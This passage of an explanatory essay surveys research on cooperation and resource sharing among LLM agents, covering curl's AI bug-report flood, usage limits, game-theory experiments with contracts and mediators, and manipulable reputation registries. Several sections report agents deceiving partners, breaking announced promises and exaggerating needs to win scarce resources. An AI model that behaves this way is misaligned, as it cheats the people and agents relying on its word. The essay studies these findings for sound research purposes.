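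ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) reported that curl received seven bug reports within 16 hours in January 2026, and that none of them described a vulnerability. Curl ended its bug bounty program that month. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that a reward gives people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems.

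The invented reports then disappeared, but good ones arrived faster than the team could handle them.

| Period | New reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Reward for each vulnerability |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | No reward |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given | No reward |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Not given | No reward |
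| Week to November 21, 2026 | 8 | None | No reward, and minor flaws handled in public |

Ending the reward probably explains only part of the improvement. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools and says many other projects saw the same change. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) lists more than 25 projects whose developers confirmed this, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. The poll was informal, but it makes a cause specific to curl less likely.

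Accurate reports can be harder to cope with than false ones, because the team can't dismiss them. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed. Somebody still has to check each claim, write a fix and work out when the flaw first appeared. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he describes spending almost every day on this work and says his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. Similar tools also tend to find the same flaws. The maintainer of HAProxy, another free program, has seen one flaw reported several days running. This resembles the copies of one model that all sent requests to the same job queue, except that here each report takes up a person's time.

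Curl's next rule, announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), would require reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly from October 26, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of reports in recent years had turned out to be below high severity. The rule puts curl's users at risk, because attackers can read about a flaw before the fix is out. Stenberg considers this unfortunate but unavoidable, and limits the risk by keeping serious flaws private.

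The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). Stenberg explained in his newsletter of October 24, 2026 that AI-assisted proposals had risen steeply and that some contributors didn't seem to understand the code their agents had written. The limit applies whether or not someone uses AI, so contributors gain nothing by hiding their AI use, as they could with the earlier form. A contributor could presumably still get around the limit by opening a second account.

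In his newsletter of November 21, 2026, Stenberg wrote that volunteers were using the public reports to contribute fixes, many of them written partly with AI. Curl had already merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. But the maintainers still review every change by hand, and Stenberg was spending more of his time on this than before. Many reports were also still arriving. In early December, the team put off a batch of 25 minor findings from an Anthropic scanning program until after the next release, according to his newsletter of December 5.

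The reporters gain recognition, and until January 2026 they could also earn money. The public gets safer software, although Stenberg says that many of the new reports concern combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The maintainers bear most of the burden through the time they spend on the reports. Curl may well benefit from these reports, unlike a shared fishery depleted by overfishing, but it would benefit more if they arrived at a pace its maintainers could manage.

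### Limits on heavy users

AI subscriptions create a similar problem among paying customers. Once someone has paid a fixed monthly fee, another hour of use costs them nothing but takes up computing capacity that others need. Agents make this problem much worse than chatbots do because they can keep working while their users sleep.

In July 2025, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, told its subscribers that it would add a weekly usage limit from August 28, on top of the existing limit that reset every five hours. In the email, reproduced in Anthropic's *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, the company said that the change would affect fewer than 5% of users. It also said that account sharing, account reselling and "advanced usage patterns like running Claude 24/7 in the background" were affecting capacity for everyone.

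Under the new limits, most users on the largest plan could still expect to keep an agent running on Sonnet 4 day and night. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* gives their expected weekly allowance as 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet allowance would also cover at least part of a second agent. The allowance for Opus, a larger model that uses more computing power, would run out in less than two days of continuous use.

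Heavy users gained the most from the old rule, and other subscribers got less reliable service as a result. Anthropic bore the cost of the extra hours because it didn't charge for them. It therefore had a financial reason to limit heavy use even if nobody else had noticed a slowdown, which is a reason for caution about its description of the limits as fairer to everyone.

From May 13 to July 19, 2026, Anthropic raised the weekly limit by 50% for most paid plans but left the five-hour limit unchanged, according to its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). The five-hour limit keeps a user from taking too much at a busy moment, and the weekly limit keeps an agent from running at that rate around the clock.

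### What experiments and real cases can each show

Jiang and colleagues used the same model behind three labels in their experiment, so they could attribute the difference in cooperation to what people believed about their opponent. Anwar and Georgalos set the payoffs in theirs, so we can calculate that people who always defected were lowering their own payoffs. We can't isolate a cause or calculate payoffs from the curl figures. Invented reports vanished within about two months of the reward ending in January 2026, but AI tools were improving at the same time, and there is no comparison case in which curl kept paying the reward.

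People in the real cases can do things that the experiments rule out by design. A laboratory participant faces one opponent or a small fixed group, makes one move per round and can't leave and return under another name. At curl, anyone can join, a banned reporter can open a new account, and one reporter can send dozens of findings at once. The AI in the prisoner's dilemma could punish a defector in the next round, whereas a maintainer may never hear from a careless reporter again. Promises and retaliation kept cooperation high in the laboratory but are much weaker here. The real cases also last long enough for people to adapt to a new rule, as the reporters did when they stopped admitting that they used AI.

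The two kinds of evidence also involve different people. Students played the guessing game and the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 for small sums, while Stenberg's account concerns his livelihood and three decades of work. But nearly everything known about the real cases comes from those who were harmed. The companies that run crawlers and the subscribers who left Claude running all night might describe the same events differently, and some of them may not have known they were causing trouble.

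A project like curl could combine the two methods. Stenberg says a good report begins with a short explanation written by a person, while many reporters leave all the writing to an AI. The project could require such an explanation from a randomly chosen half of new reporters, then compare how many reports each half sends, how many are genuine and how long the maintainers spend on them.

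## Can agreements and reputation make cooperation pay?

Agreements and reputation can make cooperation worthwhile even for an agent that pursues only its own score. In the first experiment to compare the main methods on LLM agents, contracts and mediators brought mixed groups of models most of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. Records of past behavior helped much less. But software in that experiment collected every payment, and no agent could take on a new identity. Outside that experiment, agents often break unenforced promises, and most reviewers on a large public registry of agents appear to be fake.

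### Six models told to be selfish

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral labels, so that the model couldn't recognize a game by its name. The models played four social dilemmas in every possible combination of players and made more than 50,000 decisions.

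| Game | What each player decides | All cooperate | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect, with the payoffs used earlier | 2 each | 1 each |
| Public goods, three players | Keep a point, or add it to a pot that grows by half and pays everyone equally | 1.5 each | 1 each |
| Traveler's dilemma | Name a price from 2 to 5; if the prices differ, the lower bidder gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2 | 5 each | 2 each |
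| Trust game | One player decides whether to invest more, while the other decides whether to share the returns | 10 each | 4 each |

When each game lasted a single round with no way to make agreements, the newer models nearly always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so even with reasoning switched off, so a model doesn't need lengthy reasoning to be selfish when prompted to be. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, but it still kept its point in roughly 80% of public goods games.

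The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. Each mechanism changes the rules around the game but leaves every player free to act as before and creates no extra points.

### Repetition and reputation

The simplest mechanism is to let the same players meet again. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma both players cooperate until one defects, and from then on both always defect. After each round there is a probability *δ* of another. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

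2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2.

Permanent retaliation can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. In CoopEval the chance was 80%, so an agent could expect 10 points from cooperating and 7 from defecting. The agents saw only the last three rounds, but three rounds of retaliation are enough to make defection a losing choice, since a defector gains 1 point and expects to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or almost 2.

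With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved. The calculation is the same if every later partner retaliates on behalf of the victim. However, punishment is hard to tell from cheating. Suppose B cheats A, and C then defects against B to punish it. D meets C next and sees a defection on C's record. In the simpler version that Tewolde and colleagues tested, D sees only what happened in C's recent rounds. In the fuller version, D also sees what C's partners had done before, and so can excuse C. Without that information, punishing a cheat damages the punisher's record, and a selfish player may prefer to let the cheat go.

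### Mediators and contracts

Players can also hand their decision to a mediator whose rule they know in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the useful rule is for the mediator to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table shows A's points under that rule.

| | B delegates | B cooperates without delegating | B defects without delegating |
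|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates without delegating | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A defects without delegating | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than acting alone, and it is better if B delegates too. This depends on the mediator cooperating only when both delegate. If it also cooperated when only A delegated, A would get nothing if B defected.

A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 2 points.

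| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice. Each player also has a reason to sign, because the contract applies only if both do, and without it they can expect 1 point each.

The agents had to design these mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a design, all of them voted for the designs they approved of, and the winning design applied to the game. Agents could still decline to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

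### What the theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players. If a game has an outcome that every player prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, each mechanism allows an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. In this new equilibrium, players would want to carry out every threat that keeps the others in line. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round. Reputation also needs the fuller record, because with the simpler one, cooperation may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

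However, universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism. In a repeated game where everyone else always defects, a player who cooperates only loses points. If only one player delegates, the mediator defects, so delegating achieves nothing. A contract that only one player signs has no effect. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict which equilibrium a group of LLM agents will end up in.

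### Equal guarantees, unequal results

Scores in the next table run from 0, which is what players get when everyone defects, to 1, which is what they get when everyone cooperates. The first five columns of results are for groups drawn evenly from the six models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After better-paying models spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
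| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, but their lead came mostly from the public goods game. In the trust game, simply repeating the game beat both contracts and mediation. Reputation's poor results were more consistent across games, and it didn't help at all in the traveler's dilemma.

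In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can work out what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read a history, guess from it how the other player will act and decide how to respond. Several results fit this explanation. The fuller record, which is better in theory, did worse than the simpler one. In the agents' written reasoning, doubts about other players' intentions came up in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Agents even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet. And when the researchers lowered the chance of another round, cooperation under reputation tended to rise, even though a good reputation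 is less valuable in that case. The agents clearly weren't following the strategy the proof relies on.

Contracts and mediators may owe their success as much to how the agents adopted them as to their clarity. One good proposal can serve the whole group, so a weak model can benefit from a strong model's design. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In a repeated game, each agent has to find a good strategy for itself. Tewolde makes a similar point about reputation, where the agents had no way to agree on what a record should mean. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to these particular versions of each mechanism. Replacing the histories with a single verdict, such as "in good standing", would help to separate the effect of clarity from the effect of how a mechanism is adopted.

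The gains were also uneven across models. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than an agent gets when everyone cooperates, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. A contract can therefore raise the total but leave a generous signer worse off than with no contract.

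### When users switch to better-paying models

The last column of the table shows the results of a simulation in which users keep moving to models that earn more. The six models start with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps those that earn more against the current mix gain share from the rest. With no mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, so cooperation disappears. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation becomes nearly universal.

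In their earlier simulation, Willis and colleagues found the opposite in large groups, where exploitation spread as users copied the highest-scoring agents. CoopEval's groups had only two or three players, and defectors soon faced retaliation or had to make a payment. The models that lost ground there were those that defected at the wrong time or failed to delegate. Early success did not guarantee survival. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B began with the second-best score and finished with the second-worst, because it had done well only while other weak models were common.

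This simulation can only change the mix of six existing models. It doesn't show that cooperation would survive if a developer added a new model trained to look for flaws in a mediator's rule or a contract's wording.

### Who makes sure that agents pay?

A contract deters defection only if it is enforced often enough. Suppose the payment of 2 points reaches the cooperator only with probability *q*. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2*q* points on average, while cooperating earns 2, so the contract works only if *q* is above one half. A larger payment allows weaker enforcement. If the payment is 4 points, *q* only needs to be above one quarter.

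*CoopEval* excludes unenforced promises because they don't change the payoffs. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents planned in private, what they announced and what they then did. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Models that did not treat announcements as binding had an advantage over models that did, starting in the first round and lasting through all ten. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which studies single-round games, likewise concludes that leading models easily break public promises when doing so benefits them.

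*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares promises with enforced contracts in a board game. Two copies of a model cross a small grid, and stepping on a colored square uses up a chip of that color. Each player starts with chips of mainly one color, so the players often need each other's help. A player can promise to supply the chip for a partner's later move. Without a contract, players failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures were not deliberate, because a player could run out of chips.

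When software carried out the agreed payments automatically, the players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract written as code, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language, which a separate model interpreted at every turn. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. But players with the ordinary-language contract made fewer further trades, and when they refused one, they nearly always argued that the contract had already settled the matter.

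On boards where only one player could finish alone, the code contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no clear difference to the stronger player's. A stronger player that negotiated well might refuse to sign or demand more in return. The study used mostly older models, and all but one played only one game per board and contract type, so the percentages for individual models are rough.

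Contracts also need something of value that one party can give another. When users share a token budget, they can pay each other in tokens. Payment is harder to arrange at a clinic, where most people would object to a patient buying an earlier appointment. Tewolde and colleagues mention a simpler obstacle, which is that an object somebody is attached to may be worth much less to whoever receives it. Contracts that cap each agent's use of a resource also need enforcement, as do penalties that a group chooses for itself.

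### Who can be trusted to mediate?

A mediator doesn't need to move money, but the players must trust it. In CoopEval, the mediator was software that followed a short list of rules exactly, so the agents could safely delegate to it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still often chose to act alone, which helps explain why mediation scored below contracts at first and caught up once those models became less common.

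Tewolde compares a mediator to a navigation system that plans routes for many drivers at once. The company running it could favor some customers or change the routing rule without telling anyone. A driver would have trouble noticing, because one slow journey isn't proof of either. A real mediator may therefore need outside audits, or a rule simple enough for users to check each decision afterwards.

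CoopEval's mediators also received only the number of players who had delegated, and had to choose the same action for all of them. That is enough for a prisoner's dilemma, but a mediator in a clinic would need information about whose case is urgent, and participants could lie about that. CoopEval was the first study to test mediators on LLM agents, and it didn't include a mediator that broke its own rule. Adding one that does so in, say, 5% of games would show how quickly agents stop delegating.

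### Reputation without stable identities

Reputation works only if a cheater can't start again under another name. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that finds trusting strangers and changes its name after each round gets 3 points per round instead of 2. A registration fee of more than 1 point per name would remove that gain. Treating newcomers with suspicion would also remove it, but would hurt honest newcomers too.

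Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined a reputation system for agents that is already in use. It follows ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries where anyone can register an agent and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it. Between late January and May 13, 2026, the registries on three blockchains collected more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. At most 15% of the agents on each blockchain had both a valid registration and a working service.

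The researchers traced which accounts had received their first money from the same source and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable fakes under common control. Shared funding is strong evidence of coordination but not proof. At most 1.3% of the ratings on any blockchain came with evidence that the reviewer had paid for anything or given the agent a task.

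Manipulating a score was also cheap. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m* out of 100, raising the average to a threshold *τ* takes *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) perfect ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90, which would cost less than 3 cents on the cheapest blockchain, at 0.27 cents per rating. The typical agent needed only one perfect rating, at a cost of 0.27 to 5.5 cents. The registry also didn't restrict ratings to the 100-point scale, so a single extremely low number could ruin the score of an agent with more than a thousand good ratings. The typical agent on the cheapest blockchain had earned only about 70 cents. A market with more at stake might attract both better defenses and more determined attackers.

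Limiting ratings to customers who can prove they paid would make fake ratings more expensive. But even an honest score doesn't limit how much money a buyer risks, so *AgentValve* (2026) instead describes a system that caps this amount according to how much trust honest agents have placed in the seller's part of the network. Fake identities can't raise the cap by praising one another.

Reputation can work well if identities are fixed. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), selfish agents decide whether to help a stranger they will never meet again. The giver loses less than the receiver gains, and the receiver then posts a public comment about the giver in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without comments, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped in 8% and 36% of cases. With comments, the models helped in 60% to 100% of cases. Most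 groups also withstood two attackers that never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else, because the agents checked the comments against their own experience.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good, and several models did worse even then. This supports Tewolde's suspicion that CoopEval's agents lacked a shared way to judge a record. A comment such as "refused to help, though others had helped it" includes a judgment, whereas agents who see only a list of past moves must each judge it for themselves. However, future rounds also counted for much more in this experiment than in CoopEval, which makes a good reputation more valuable, so the comments may not explain the whole difference. When the agents knew how many rounds were left, most reasoning models stopped cooperating even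 with gossip, as theory predicts for selfish players.

### Cooperating with an agent that thinks alike

Agents might also cooperate without a contract or a record if each knows that the other makes similar decisions. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested did so, as described earlier. The payoffs determine how similar the players must be. Suppose both players are defecting, and each believes that if it switched, the other would switch too with probability *b*. Switching to cooperation is then worth 2*b*, and continuing to defect is worth 1, so cooperation is better if *b* is above one half. The threshold is the same if both players are cooperating, because switching to defection is worth *b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*, which is less than the 2 from continuing to cooperate only if *b* is above one half. The models that responded in this way reached full cooperation at a reported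 similarity of 60% to 80%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's and defecting earns one more point whatever the other player has chosen. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because a player's own choice is evidence of what a similar player will do. GPT-5.4 Mini, which always defected, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker.

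Using this in practice requires a measure of similarity. Kundu and colleagues compared models' answers to sets of 150 questions and gave each pair its similarity score before play. Scores from moral dilemmas or a personality test led to about 72% of the gain from full cooperation. Scores from a very hard exam led to almost none, because the models' answers differed too much. Kundu and colleagues rank the 72% just above mediation, but they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's average over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts all did better, at 77% to 84%. Similarity also helped much less in a game with more than two players.

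The larger problem is that agents trust the similarity score too easily. When models read each other's answers and reasoning to judge how similar they were, they rated themselves as very similar even on the exam where their answers mostly disagreed, and recovered 62% of the possible gain there. Trusting the score helped both players in this experiment, where each saw a score and most were inclined to act on it. But an agent that had learned to defect could send a false score and take 3 points from every partner that believed it. Even a true score might help sellers' agents cooperate at their buyers' expense.

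## Do quotas, penalties and group rules protect a shared resource?

Quotas protect a shared resource when software enforces them, when their total stays within what the resource can sustain, and when they also bind the most powerful agent. Penalties that agents impose on one another are less dependable, because the agent that punishes takes a loss for the benefit of the others. Voting on a common rule has helped some groups of agents last longer. Many ways of dividing a scarce resource let agents gain by exaggerating what they need.

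### Four ways to limit use

A fixed quota gives each agent a set amount for an hour, a day or a task. It is easy to check, but agents can't use what others leave unused. A quota can even encourage waste if next month's amount depends on this month's use, because an agent that needs little then has a reason to use up the rest.

Fair-share scheduling gives unused shares to agents that want more, and it often gives priority to those that have used the least so far. *Credit Fairness* (2026) studies pools whose members' needs change from round to round, and defines standards for such schemes. No resource should sit idle while a member could use it, no member should do worse than it would with a fixed share of its own, and no member should be able to get more in the current round by misstating its need. The last standard doesn't cover later rounds, so an agent whose work can wait might understate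 its need now if using less earns it priority later.

A price or an auction makes agents pay for what they take, and the resource goes to whoever pays the most. This puts the resource to its most valuable use only if the users can afford similar amounts.

The usual method for a queue is exponential backoff, in which an agent doubles its wait after each refused request, from one second to two, then four and so on. The waits after ten refusals add up to about 17 minutes. An agent sending 30 requests a second, the rate in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, would send more than 30,000 in that time. The waits need a random element, because copies of one model that reach a full queue together would otherwise all retry together. Backoff also relies on agents choosing to comply unless the queue itself rejects early requests, since an agent that keeps asking is likely to get the next free slot first.

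### Dividing 60 units among four agents

Suppose agents A, B, C and D want 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, but the budget is only 60. Each unit is worth 1 point to A's user, 3 to B's, 2 to C's and 4 to D's, up to the amount the agent wants.

| | Wants | Value per unit | Equal caps | Fair share | Proportional cut | Highest declared value first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 15 | 16.7 | 24 | 0 |
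| B | 30 | 3 | 15 | 16.7 | 18 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 15 | 16.7 | 12 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Units left idle | | | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total value | | | 130 | 140 | 126 | 170 |

Equal caps of 15 waste 5 units, because D wants only 10. Fair sharing splits those 5 among the other three. D gains nothing by asking for more than it needs, but if it carelessly asks for 15, the 5 units go to waste again.

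A proportional cut that gives every agent 60% of its request rewards exaggeration. If A asks for 120 units instead of 40, the requests add up to 180 and each agent gets a third of its request. A then has all 40 units it wanted, and B's share falls from 18 to 10. If the others triple their requests too, the division goes back to what it was, but the requests no longer show how much each agent needs.

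Serving the highest declared values first produces the most value if the agents are honest. If agents can exaggerate without penalty, A can claim that its units are worth 5 points each. A then gets 40 units, D gets 10 and B gets the last 10. The total value drops to 110, less than under any of the other methods.

The comparison also assumes that a partly filled request is still useful. In the token-budget tests described earlier, only finished jobs counted, so cutting every job's tokens by 40% could have left every job unfinished.

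*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) examines a planner who divides a resource assuming that agents report their needs truthfully. Agents gain the most from exaggerating their needs when the resource is moderately scarce. When it is very scarce, even a large request gets little, and when it is plentiful, everyone gets what they need anyway.

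LLM agents can find and use such openings. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares rules that assign agents to places according to the preferences they report. The Boston mechanism fills each place from the agents that ranked it first before it considers anyone else. Agents that misreported their preferences under this rule often got a better place and left another agent with a worse one. Few agents that misreported under another rule, EADA, gained in this way. The agents could see everyone's preferences and the number of places, so lying successfully may be harder when they know less.

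### Making exaggeration expensive

One remedy is to charge each agent the value that the others lose because of its share. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction works this way, and it makes truthful reporting the best strategy in a broad class of problems, as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) explains. In the example, A's lie reduces what the other three get from 170 points to 70, so A would pay 100 points for units that are worth 40 to its user. If everyone is honest, B, C and D each pay 1 point per unit, which is what that unit would have been worth to A, and all three still gain more than they pay.

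*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a related rule for requests that a provider must either accept in full or reject. A successful agent pays the lowest value it could have declared and still been accepted. Declaring less can't lower its payment, and declaring more than the true value only risks making it pay more than that value.

A simpler scheme charges agents their bids. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao and Zhang, 2026) sets up a game in which each agent's share of a fixed capacity equals its share of all the bids. With a capacity of 60, bids of 4, 3, 2 and 1 divide it the same way as the proportional cut, but an agent that triples its bid now pays three times as much. If all four agents double their bids, though, each pays twice as much for the same share.

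Bidding for priority works only if the currency has another use, such as buying tokens on a later night. Otherwise, an agent loses nothing by bidding high. Where users shouldn't pay for priority, as at a clinic, someone has to check their claims of need instead.

### Passing limits down to sub-agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a four-agent research system that an engineering team set up in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and led to a $47,000 bill because the system had no budget limit or stopping condition.

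Their remedy is a kind of work order, unlike the payment agreements described above. It states what the agent receives, what it must deliver and which tools it may use. It also sets limits on time and on resources such as tokens, web searches and money. The agent succeeds if it meets enough of a list of weighted criteria, and exceeding any limit ends the work.

An agent that hands work to sub-agents must divide its own token budget among them, so their budgets can't add up to more than its own. It can split the budget equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or by negotiation with a cap on each request. Ye and Tan suggest holding 10% to 15% in reserve. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens could reserve 10,000 and give three sub-agents 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 go back to the shared pool, which grows from 10,000 to 22,000.

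In the largest test in *Agent Contracts*, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. The pair attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The pair also solved five fewer problems with the limits, and its success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That drop was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss. The token limit may have mattered little, since even the unlimited runs averaged less than 50,000 tokens. The agents with limits also saw how many tokens they had used, so these warnings and the lower cap on rounds may explain much of the saving.

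Tighter limits can reduce quality. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle solved 70%, while agents with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds solved 86%.

Another test gave three agents a shared token budget for researching 50 topics. Their individual limits never added up to more than the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it. The software learns how many tokens a model has used only after the model finishes its response, so it can block the next call but can't stop one already under way from exceeding the limit. An operator who can't allow any overrun should set the limits below the true budget.

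If an agent crashes after spending its token allowance and its replacement starts from an old record, the replacement can spend the same tokens again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore treats a budget as credit that only one agent can hold at a time, even when parts of the system lose contact.

The agents in these tests worked together on one task, so none of them was defending a different user's share. The results support using software limits to control total use, but they don't support any particular way of dividing that total among rivals.

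### Who pays for punishment?

Where nobody can enforce a quota from outside, agents may have to punish one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they would. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, and contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally among the group's members.

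Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or penalize one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a penalty took three away. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group and one of them contributes nothing. It keeps 20 tokens but gives up a return of 20 × 1.6/7, or 4.6, so it gains 15.4. If the other six each spend one token on penalties, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. If only five do, it loses 15 and still comes out slightly ahead. Once it starts to contribute, every member gets 4.6 more tokens per round, including any that never paid for the penalties. Punishment is therefore also a public good, and each agent has a reason to leave it to the others.

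The table shows the results for nine versions of the models and for people in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design. A free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riders | Penalties per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
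| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns. The four models without extended reasoning cooperated more over time. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini gradually stopped contributing, while o3-mini on its low and medium settings kept contributing about half of its tokens regardless of what happened in the game. The other two reasoning models swung between cooperating and defecting, though each played only one full game. Reasoning models contributed less overall, as in Li and Shirado's experiment, but not all of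 them were free-riders.

All the models used rewards more than penalties, while people used penalties more. Penalties can leave the whole group worse off, because each one destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The o3-mini agents on the high setting contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each per round, but penalties reduced this to 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

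Since the agents chose their own groups, these results can't show that sanctions caused the high contributions. The models that joined the sanctioning group may already have been more cooperative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares the same game with and without penalties. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered LLM agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents also tended to punish those who contributed more. Some of this may be measurement error, because a program had to convert the agents' written decisions into numbers.

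### Voting on a limit

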